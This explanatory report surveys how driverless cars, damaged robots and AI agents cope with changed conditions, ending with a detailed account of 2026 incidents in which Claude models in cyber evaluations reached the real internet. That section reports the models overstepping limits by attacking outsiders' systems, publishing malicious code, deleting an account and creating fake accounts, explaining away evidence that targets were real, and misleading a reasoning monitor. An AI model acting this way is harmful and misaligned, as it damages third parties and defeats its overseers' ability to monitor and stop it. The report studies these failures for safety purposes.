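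The 13 freeway incidents in spring were also clustered on just three dates, so counting them as 13 independent mistakes would be misleading. Cars with the same software will probably make the same error when they reach the same cones, but the first car to enter a closed lane could warn the ones behind it. On 18 May, such a warning might have kept up to six cars out.

### How rare these failures are

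Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn freeway incidents, and its overall safety record is good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by the company's own analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Rivers also cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

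Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but the gap is so large that only a very big error in the comparison would close it. If the figures are even roughly right, replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers because of the power cut or the closed lanes would lead to more injuries.

The figures are much weaker evidence about freeway construction zones. They end in June, before the autumn incidents, and they exclude incidents in which nobody is hurt. They also combine all of Waymo's driving, although only some of its areas ever had freeway service. California's decision to take the cars off freeways but leave them on city streets fits this evidence well.

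Average performance is even weaker evidence about a fallback that cars seldom use. After the 2023 collision, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall driving and safety records, and the chief executive reportedly called the collision an "edge case". But NHTSA reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians and found only five collisions. Millions of miles of ordinary driving had therefore given Cruise almost no evidence about what its cars would do after hitting a person.

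## Robots that adapt after damage or disturbance

A driverless taxi with a fault can stop and wait for someone to collect it, but a robot inspecting a nuclear plant or the seabed may be out of reach. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep damaged robots moving. This is difficult because a robot usually has to act to find out which actions still work, and each failed attempt may damage it further.

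### A map of gaits prepared in advance

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a set of alternative gaits before it was damaged. Each gait is specified by 36 numbers, too many to search on a damaged robot, so they described each gait by six numbers, the share of time that each leg spends on the ground. With five levels per leg, there are 15,625 combinations. They simulated millions of gaits on an undamaged robot and kept the fastest they found for each combination. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

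When the robot's performance drops, it tries the most promising gait on the map, measures its speed and corrects the predictions for similar gaits as well. In simplified form, each prediction changes by

r × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait)

where r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar a gait is to the tested one. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, which relies on a leg that has broken, and A manages only 0.05. Gait B uses the legs in much the same way (r = 0.8), so its prediction falls from 0.29 to 0.09. Gait C hardly uses the broken leg (r = 0.1), and its prediction falls only from 0.26 to about 0.24, so the robot tries C next. The full method also favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain. The search ends when a tested gait reaches 90% of the best speed predicted anywhere on the map. The robot never finds out which leg is broken.

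Cully and colleagues tested this on a real robot with four kinds of damage, ranging from a shortened leg to two missing legs. The damage slowed its standard gait from 0.24 metres per second to 0.05 or less, while the new gaits reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24. The robot found a new gait in a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds, and seldom needed more than 16 trials. They ran 40 searches for each kind of damage, so this is strong evidence. A similar search without the map found no working gait.

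The map depends on a simulator, but in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) built a repertoire from five hours of movement on a real four-legged robot. It outperformed the comparison method in three of five real damage cases, and in one case the robot recovered within eight tries. But they made only two runs, and some gaits relied on the same legs, so damage to those legs disabled several gaits at once.

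Short trials can also mislead. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, simulated a six-legged robot that starts each try in whatever position the last one left it. Kim's method uses long simulated runs to predict which of 24 gaits will keep working, then allows at most ten short tries. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the gait it chose scored 0.086 higher than the old gait and 0.106 higher than the gait chosen by a search modelled on Cully's, so the Cully-style search did slightly worse than no adaptation. That search was a simplified version with a far smaller map, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it shows that a search can leave a robot worse off than not adapting. Kim's own method was not clearly better than keeping the old gait once the average included the tries themselves. Scores also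 stayed low after amputations.

### Estimating the change while walking

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) argue that a walking robot has to adapt within a fraction of a second to avoid falling, and that even three to five minutes of failed walking could seriously damage it. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, does nearly all the learning in simulation.

The simulator supplies 17 facts about the robot and the ground, such as the load, the friction and the strength of each motor. One network compresses them into eight numbers, and the policy learns to walk with those numbers as an extra input. A real robot cannot observe these facts directly, so another network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently on oil than on concrete. This second network updates its estimate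 ten times a second while the robot walks, so the robot does not need a separate step to detect a change or decide to switch.

In simulation, the method succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 62.4% for a robust policy trained on the same range of conditions and 76.2% for a policy given the actual conditions. On the real 12 kg robot, it succeeded in 90% of runs across an oily plastic sheet and in 70% down the steps of a hiking trail, although its training included no stairs. But training varied the motors' strength by only 10% either way, so a dead motor was far outside the training range.

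In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on a large variety of randomly generated robots and gave it up to 18 seconds of memory, which it keeps after a fall. One real four-legged robot with a locked knee walked on its other three legs, although training had not included locked joints. In simulation, five seconds of practice raised the score of an unfamiliar two-legged robot from 0.87 to 0.96. In extreme cases the policy improves by falling and trying again, which suits only robots that can survive a fall.

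Other researchers prepare robots for particular faults. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes separate policies for the loss of one front leg, one hind leg or both hind legs. With both hind legs lost, the robot drags its body. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) reports tests, on flat ground only, in which a 68 kg robot suddenly lost power in a joint. As *FT-WBC* (2026) points out, preparing a robot for a fixed list of faults does not fully prepare it for others.

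### Detecting a change without knowing the remedy

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, large learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen current policies, most of them of this type, in 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. The two runs in a pair were identical until something changed in one of them, such as the position of the target or the camera. These changes lowered every policy's success rate, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. One of the best policies fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. Giving policies new images more often did not eliminate the loss, so outdated information cannot be the whole explanation.

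Several groups are building alarms for such policies. *Progress Probes* (2026) describes a small monitor that uses the policy's internal activity. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets the alarm threshold from successful runs and lets it vary during a task. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for unfamiliar scenes. Because these can be harmless, it also checks whether successive plans agree where they overlap.

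These alarms are not yet precise. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that combines two detectors. It caught every failure in its tests, but its false alarms rose to 13%. If that means 13% of successful runs set off an alarm, a robot that fails in 10 of every 100 runs would get 10 true alarms and about 12 false ones. Detectors may also become unreliable when conditions shift, a problem that *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses.

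*Progress Probes* reports detection time as the average alarm time over failed runs in which the alarm went off. Unlike a CUSUM detector's delay, this average is measured from the start of the run and leaves out missed failures, so a detector that misses every late failure can look fast.

Even perfect detection of a change doesn't settle how a robot should respond. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) studied a simulated two-legged walker whose torso became three or five times heavier. A detector measured how far the walker's recent camera images were from familiar ones. With its threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of familiar data, it caught more than 95% of the data from every heavier torso, including weights it had not encountered before. But the eight methods Zhao tried for telling familiar weight changes from new ones did little better than guessing.

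A detector that measures only how far a situation is from familiar ones can't determine which correction the robot needs. Suppose a robot's hand drifts 2 cm to the left in one case and 2 cm to the right in another, and both look equally unfamiliar. The detector raises the same alarm for both, although they need opposite corrections.

Zhao's remedy leaves the original controller alone and adds a separate correction for each known change:

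action = original action + correction for this change

The corrections raised the walker's score by 5 to 8 points, consistently over 30 paired runs. But the score without correction was only about 26, compared with more than 930 under some milder changes to the simulator, so the corrected walker was still failing almost completely. The alternatives lowered the walker's score under normal conditions. Retraining the controller directly reduced it by 20 to 50 points, and applying one correction everywhere reduced it by 410.

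When Zhao weakened the motors instead, the learned correction seemed to lower the average score from 65 to 48. The training compared better runs with worse ones, but scores with weak motors ranged from about 15 to 90 even without any correction, so much of the difference was probably luck. Wibowo and colleagues likewise leave open the problem of identifying the source of an unknown change.

### RoboThink

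A correction is easier to find if the robot compares what it commanded with what happened. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent to do this. In the main tests, a simulated fault adds a fixed offset, called a drift, to every movement command of a robot arm. A learned policy plans the movements in short chunks, and the agent, Claude Opus 5.5, checks on it after each of the first three chunks and then after every fourth.

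The agent receives recent camera images and a table of commanded and actual movements. In one run, the hand had moved 2.1 cm too far left and 1.4 cm too far forward, and turned about 7 degrees too far. The errors were in the same direction in both chunks so far, so the agent concluded that they came from a constant bias rather than noise. It estimates the direction and rough size of the drift along each axis, and a template turns this estimate into an instruction to push the opposite way.

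The policy has to learn to follow such advice. When Zhang and colleagues added advice to the instructions of a policy that had not been trained to use it, success under random drift fell from 42% to 16%, and the policy moved the same way even when the advice was reversed. They therefore trained it on identical situations in which different advice called for different movements, so that it could not succeed by ignoring the advice.

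The table gives success rates over 45 runs per condition. A constant drift is the same in every run, while a random drift differs from run to run.

| | Constant drift | Random drift | No drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 9% | 42% | 96% |
| RoboThink | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Agent's estimate subtracted from each command | 84% | 93% | 93% |

The method in the last row uses the agent's estimate without any special training of the policy and does about as well, but the designer must already know that the fault is an offset in the commands. A cheaper language model given only the table of movements, with no images, still reached 78% and 76% under drift. Most of the useful information was evidently in the table, so an ordinary adaptive controller could probably have corrected this fault, and faster.

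A language model should have more of an advantage with faults that nobody anticipated, but one test of such a fault gives only modest support for this. The fault pulled the robot's hand down whenever it held an object. RoboThink, this time with GPT-6 Astra as the agent, raised success from 41% to 59%, while simple subtraction reached 56%.

When there was no drift, false alarms reduced the success rate by 7 percentage points, or three runs out of 45. Two repeats of the training gave losses of one run and five runs, so the true figure is uncertain. Under constant drift, the agent raised the success rate by 78 points. By the switching rule from the first section, keeping the agent on therefore improves overall success if more than about 8% of runs have constant drift. For random drift, where the gain is 42 points, the threshold is about 14%.

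Zhang and colleagues also tried calling the agent only after the policy had failed, then restarting from the same position. This succeeded 97% of the time without drift and 84% of the time with either kind of drift. It avoids almost all the harm from false alarms, but only in tasks where a failed first attempt does no lasting damage.

The agent was slower to notice when the drift changed. In one test, the constant drift reversed partway through the run, and the agent reported this one call late, after the arm had made about 40 more movements. Until then, the policy was still subtracting the original drift d when the actual drift was −d, so the hand was off by 2d, twice the error it would have had with no correction. The success rate was 51%. After Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that the drift might change, the agent reported the reversal at the first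 opportunity and the success rate rose to 71%.

Each call took a median of 8.2 seconds, during which the arm held still. A successful run took 55 seconds, compared with 11 for the policy alone. Such pauses are usually acceptable for an arm at a table, but not for a robot in mid-stride.

RoboThink also could not make up for skills that the policy lacked. When tests combined scene changes like those in *LIBERO-MAX* with a random drift, RoboThink raised success only from 4% to 20%. The agent could describe what had gone wrong, but the policy had never learned the movements that the new scene required.

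A policy sometimes fails at a task it has learned because the robot starts from the wrong position. In another test, the user corrected the robot after it had begun the wrong task. Given only the new instruction, the policy completed the right task in 7% of runs. When the robot first retraced its movements with its gripper open, success rose to 91%, because this returned it to a position from which the policy could do the task. A robot may therefore have to return to familiar conditions before it switches to another policy. That return is impossible after an irreversible error, such as dropping a glass.

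### Ensembles that repair themselves

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of networks that correct one another after a sensor fault, whereas RoboThink's policy gets its corrections from outside. Each network receives a different random selection of the robot's sensor readings, so a faulty sensor affects only some of the networks.

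Each network proposes an action μ and a variance σ², which is large when the network is unsure. The controller combines the proposals one at a time. If the running result has mean m and variance v, the next proposal moves the mean to

m + k(μ − m), where k = v / (v + σ²)

Suppose a network with reliable inputs proposes an action of 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, and one with a faulty sensor proposes 0.9 with a variance of 0.09. Then k, the weight on the second proposal, is 0.1, and the combined action is 0.27, close to the proposal with the lower variance. After every step, each network is adjusted towards the combined action, and networks with higher variance are adjusted more.

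Lemmel and colleagues shifted the reading of one joint angle on a simulated four-legged robot, which stopped it from walking. Groups of networks that each received 50% or 70% of the sensor readings returned close to their original performance over 100 episodes. A group whose networks each received all the readings did not recover, and neither did any group with learning switched off. When a different sensor failed completely, the robot recovered only partly. In a test with steadily growing sensor noise, another simulated robot travelled further before collapsing.

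The method relies on some networks remaining sound and being more confident than the misled ones. If each of five networks has a 50% chance of using a given sensor, the chance that all five use it is about 3%. If two sensors fail together, the chance that every network uses at least one of them is about 24%. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested several faults at once. They also describe no limit on how far the networks can change, such as the one on the Space Launch System's controller, so a confident but wrong majority could pull the sound networks away from the right action.

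### Preparing before the change or learning after it

| | Prepared before the change | Needed after it | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cully and colleagues | Map of 13,000 gaits | About 8 trials | Real robots |
| Kumar and colleagues | Policy and estimator | Half a second of movement | Real robot and simulation |
| Liu and colleagues | Policy with a long memory | Seconds, sometimes falls | Real robots and simulation |
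| RoboThink | Policy trained to take advice | Several calls of about 8 seconds | Simulation |
| Lemmel and colleagues | Networks with different inputs | Up to 100 episodes | Simulation |
| Zhao | One correction per known change | Recognising the change | Simulation |

All these systems prepare something in advance, and the fastest leave very little to learn afterwards. Rapid motor adaptation only has to estimate eight numbers. Cully's robot chooses from an existing list, but it tests its choices in the real world, which protects it against errors in the simulator. Real-world testing seems better when the damage is severe and the robot can stop between tries. For a slippery floor or a heavier load, estimating the change while moving is much safer.

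Preparation helps less when a robot has a new body or an unforeseen fault. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) describes a test in which a soft robot has both an unfamiliar shape and a new fault. The robot has nine complete trials to find a better gait, with no repertoire to draw on, and falls back on its old gait if it finds none. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) instead searches for a new gait in a fast simulation of the damaged body. Failed attempts in simulation have no consequences for the robot, but the simulation has to match the damage.

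The number of failures a real robot can risk depends on how much damage each one is likely to do. If each failed try has a 1% chance of causing mission-ending damage, eight failures carry a risk of about 8%, fifty about 40% and a hundred about 63%. At 5% per try, even eight carry a risk of 34%. In their laboratory tests, Kumar and colleagues normally ran five trials per method, but stopped after two if a method failed drastically, to protect the robot. It is therefore realistic to allow most walking robots a few trials, but not a hundred.

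The evidence from real robots is also older than the most ambitious claims. Cully's, Kumar's, Liu's and Grillotti's teams all used real robots, as did some of the 2026 studies of walking with particular faults. RoboThink, the self-repairing ensembles, Zhao's corrections and Kim's gait search have run only in simulation, where a robot that falls can start the next episode undamaged. NASA's F-15 was much harder to land using only its engines than it had been in the simulator, and these methods could likewise prove harder to use on real robots.

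## Language-model agents that took the real internet for a simulation

Researchers train agents in simulators partly because a robot that falls there does no damage. But an agent can do a lot of damage if it keeps acting as if it were in an exercise after its surroundings have become real. This happened in 2026 with several Claude models, the language models made by Anthropic. Anthropic had told them they were in an exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet, and in seven test runs they attacked outsiders' computers.

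### What had changed and what the models could see

Every run was a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking ability in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. The instructions did not define which systems the model could attack, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, as is usual in such tests. In each run, the model worked for 10 to 34 hours without any human taking part, so it had nobody to ask.

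Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents, which the company found in July by searching 141,006 test runs. The company found a fourth in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

The change was hard to see because it mostly affected the consequences of the models' actions. Commands that harm nobody when used to break into a simulated server do harm when sent to a real company, but they can return much the same text in both cases. Designers of these exercises also add realistic details, so a target's realism is weak evidence that it is real. The models received accurate readings but false information in their instructions, unlike the pilots of Air France 447, whose speed sensors gave false readings.

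Still, weak signs add up if an agent keeps count of them. Suppose a model starts by putting the chance that it is on the real internet at one in a thousand, and each output from its tools is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One output raises the chance to about one in 500, which is easy to dismiss. Ten raise it to about 50%, and twenty to 99.9%. Real outputs would add up more slowly because they overlap in what they reveal. An agent that dismisses each output that doesn't disprove the simulation by itself will never learn from weak signs that it is on the real internet. Shewhart's control chart has the same weakness because it also judges each point separately.

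### Three models and three conclusions

Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet on its 30th of nearly 1,900 actions. It planned to upload malicious software to a public code registry, expecting the fictional company to install it from there. When it encountered the registry's protection against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it wrote that a real upload would be an unacceptable attack on outsiders, but then decided that the internet was probably simulated.

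The model had poor reasons for treating the internet as a simulation. The websites' security certificates were genuine, but it did not recognise the authorities that had issued them. It also treated the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as a sign of staging. A model in use will nearly always encounter dates later than its training data, so a late date can't distinguish a real setting from a staged one. The model never systematically tested whether the setting was real. It published the software, and 15 outside systems ran it. These were probably all security companies' scanners, but the model treated them as scripted actors. One of these systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real company's database.

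An internal research model of roughly the same ability worked on its exercise as intended until the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, it reached the real internet and spent about 50,000 tokens of reasoning and tests on whether it was real. Some results did suggest a simulation, such as the absence of a well-known public data store and some implausibly fast replies. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, took neighbouring computers for other contestants' targets and broke into one. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

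After failing to find the data on its fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name and correctly wrote that its website was real and had real users. It still assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and its machine could reach the site. It then downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked this company.

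In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and then attacked an outsider's machine. It considered the possibility that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its July account

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably reasonably, that the systems were part of the exercise. The company was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

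Anthropic withdrew this account in September. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their written reasoning. A model's written reasoning may leave out things that affect its actions, or justify something the model would have done anyway. The company's researchers therefore replayed parts of the transcripts with changes to find out what the actions depended on. They concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. They found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done.

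Three failures can lead to the same attack. An agent may not notice that its situation has changed, as was largely true of the early Opus 4.6, it may notice the signs and explain them away, or it may accept that the situation is real and carry on regardless. Better signals help only an agent that doesn't notice the change. An agent that explains the signs away needs someone or something else to judge the evidence, and one that carries on regardless needs a rule that ties its actions to its conclusions.

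### Explaining the evidence away

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, the researchers showed each tool output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question.

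The gap overstates the bias somewhat. The copies had not read the statement that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt that the system was real, and the researchers asked them directly whether it was. The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, which was already considering that question when it saw the outputs. It took 31% of the outputs as signs of a real system, compared with 66% when a separate copy judged them one at a time.

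The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is stronger evidence. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging a possible real effect |
|---|---|
| Soon after it committed to the upload (about action 70) | About 88% |
| Up to about action 170 | About 60% |
| Action 250 | About 15% |
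| When it published the software (about action 1,400) | Near zero |
| After about action 1,690 | About 30 to 40% |

The statement about internet access was there from the start, so it can't explain the decline. The model acknowledged the signs of a real internet less and less even as they accumulated. The late rise came just after software replaced the model's long working record with a summary. But an earlier summary was followed by a fall, so clearing the record doesn't reliably fix the problem.

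The answers also depended on who would read them. When the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

In one exchange at action 81, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, which was probably enough reason to stop under the switching rule from the first section. If abandoning a harmless exercise does 1 unit of harm and attacking a real outsider does 50 units more harm than stopping, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, the model called its 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2% without any new evidence. It added that the next step was harmless and that it would abort if it met a genuine-looking identity check. In the original run, it had spent some 260 actions looking for a phone number it needed to register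 an email address. When the researchers challenged it in this way at other points, it took back its admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's written reasoning called the environment simulated, tools that translate the model's internal activity into text produced descriptions of a real environment. This does not show that the model knew its reasoning was wrong. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

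The written reasoning also misled a language-model monitor that the company tested, which reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage and unusually reckless acts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation made them seem permissible. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The monitor flagged the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it had caused, and it flagged nothing once the reasoning was removed. It is probably safer to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ.

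### Noticing and carrying on

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, making the internet look more real should have reduced the attacks. The researchers tested this by editing the transcript just before important decisions and letting the model continue. When the model was about to commit to the upload, they added technical details typical of a live system. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead hardly changed. For Opus 4.7, the researchers varied the signs of reality and of permission separately.

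| Added to the transcript | Replays that went ahead |
|---|---|
| **Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload** | |
| Nothing | About 45% |
| Technical details typical of a live system | About 45% |
| A line stating that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| **Opus 4.7, at the real company's site** | |
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
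| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Mythos 5 therefore responded to an outright statement but not to evidence, even when it had drawn the right conclusion from the evidence. This matters because agents are seldom told so clearly that the world has changed. Even with the statement, in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated registry on which to carry out the same plan.

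The results for Opus 4.7 look less alarming. It already wrote that the site was real, so more evidence of this did not change its behavior, but signs that it lacked permission did. With the notice in place, nearly all of its remaining activity only read pages or data.

Opus 4.7's mistake also seems easy to expose. It said yes in 75% of cases when asked whether it had authorisation, but when asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it did not. It raised the matter unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. An agent could be required to answer the second question before touching any system its instructions don't name, which would take very little time in a run lasting many hours. The 100% result may overstate how well this works, because a pointed question can hint at the expected answer, and the researchers found that their wording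 affected the replies.

The timing of a reminder also mattered. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied the number of turns between the reminder and the decision.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of the model's own activity cancelled more than half of the reminder's effect. A rule stated once at the start of a 1,900-action run may therefore have little effect by the end. It would be safer to repeat the rule right before each risky action, or to enforce it with software that can block the action.

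### Whether the model that stopped would do so again

The internal research model was the only one of the three to stop after recognising a real target, but that stop, which in July looked like a sign of progress, was lucky, or at least unusual at that point. When the researchers restarted the model from the moment it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

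The evidence still affected the model's behavior. The model never backed off when an obviously fictitious company name replaced the real one. It always backed off when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and it backed off 14% of the time when they used a neutral opening.

It is unclear what the 5.5% figure implies for a long run. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But a model that has reasoned its way to continuing once will probably do so again for the same reasons, and might never stop. Anthropic leaves open which case is closer to the truth. Even if the chances are independent, the model could do substantial damage in 120 actions.

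The model's predictions of its own behavior were no more reliable. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. It continued its task in 210 of those 225, usually after arguing that the target was simulated, though it sometimes narrowed what it would do.

### How newer models behave

The company then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. An automated tester played the role of the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person.

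| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved far better than Mythos 5, but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The results therefore look more like a recovery from an unusually bad model than steady improvement. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order.

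In every harmful run of the replication, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. Even with better statistics, the replication couldn't measure how often the same model would wrongly reach that conclusion on the real internet.

Replaying the original transcripts avoids some of this difficulty, because their tool outputs came from real systems. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time. At the point where the internal research model turned to its neighbours' computers, Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did. A model that handles one misleading situation well can evidently fail in another that looks similar. Each replay covered a single turn after another model's actions, so the results are only a rough guide to what either model would do in its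 own run.

### The British replay

In all of these experiments, the company was investigating its own models. It has signed an agreement that gives METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not seem to have published any findings on these incidents yet. The best outside check so far comes from a separate incident in Britain.

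The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during its own security tests in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so these runs did not depend on the same configuration error.

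The institute's researchers later replayed the scenario in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for treating the people as simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so the problem isn't confined to one model's training.

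The model seems to have noticed and carried on, which fits the finding that evidence that the environment was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it seems, because a model that recognises the harm when asked may not have considered it while attacking.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Such awareness may make a model behave worse, if it takes its victims to be fake, or better, if it takes its conduct to be under judgement. In either case, an evaluator can't tell from the test how the model would treat real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend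 that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. That seems right, because the models in these incidents wrote that they were in a simulation when they were not.

Someone watching the runs could have ended them, whatever the models had concluded. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents at several organisations had different causes but a common failure, which was a lack of monitoring.

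### Giving an agent a way to stop

All the Claude models had tasks that they could not finish, or had failed to finish, by the intended means. The early Opus 4.6 recognised this and tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so, which the designers had provided without checking, did not work. The model tried seven more times during the run.

The internal research model behaved very differently when the researchers changed its instructions to say that it could end the task, without penalty, if a fault in its environment had made the task impossible. When restarted from the point where its target had disappeared, it gave up within four turns in every replay. When restarted from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The option to quit seems to work best before an agent has started looking for another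 way to succeed.

Training can also make a model more or less willing to stop. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that concludes during training that it is in a simulation is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the website or application was not real. It learned this habit, or at least kept it, where it did no harm. The rate fell during training, so training does not seem to have rewarded the habit directly. Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

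The company had also developed training tasks that were impossible by design and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and partly because its staff found the version trained without them more usable. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, the researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, its average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. The test used only twelve scenarios, but the difference is large.

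### Errors to work around and errors that should end the task

An agent that stops at every unexpected message would be useless, so it has to distinguish anomalies it can work around from those that should end the task. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, OpenAgent, that tests this among other things. They trained versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools, such as a phone number lookup and a distance calculator. One version learned by imitating successful examples, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers in the right format. The researchers then changed the wording of the requests, the tools or the tools' responses.

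The table gives the accuracy of the version trained by reinforcement learning. The figures for changed responses are averages over three tools.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No change | 91% |
| An error message names a replacement tool | 89% |
| An error message states a new required value | 84% |
| An error message gives no guidance | 68% |
| The tool returns nothing | 63% |
| The tools have to run in the reverse order | 44% |

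The model adapted well when a message included instructions for what to do, and much less well when it had to work out the problem itself. The version trained by imitation did worse in every row. It often treated an error message as a normal result and continued with its plan. Some changes, such as receiving the same information in a different format, hardly affected either version.

Agents made a different kind of mistake when their tools changed. Lv and colleagues kept a familiar tool's name but rewrote its description so that the tool no longer did the job. The agent trained by imitation tended to keep using the tool, relying on the memorised name. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency without eliminating it. A trained policy can therefore fail after a change even when the tool's documentation states the change.

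Both versions did badly when a necessary tool had failed and no other could replace it. The only correct response was to say so, but the version trained by imitation refused in only 0.2% of these cases, down from 12.2% before this training. The version trained by reinforcement learning usually recognised the failure but often answered anyway. In one example, it noted that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers teach a model that every problem has an answer. This explanation is plausible and also fits the behaviour of the Claude models that kept looking for a target after theirs had disappeared.

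They then mixed altered examples into the imitation training, to find out which kinds of practice would help.

| Altered examples in training | Change in accuracy when an error names a replacement tool | Refusals when no tool can do the job |
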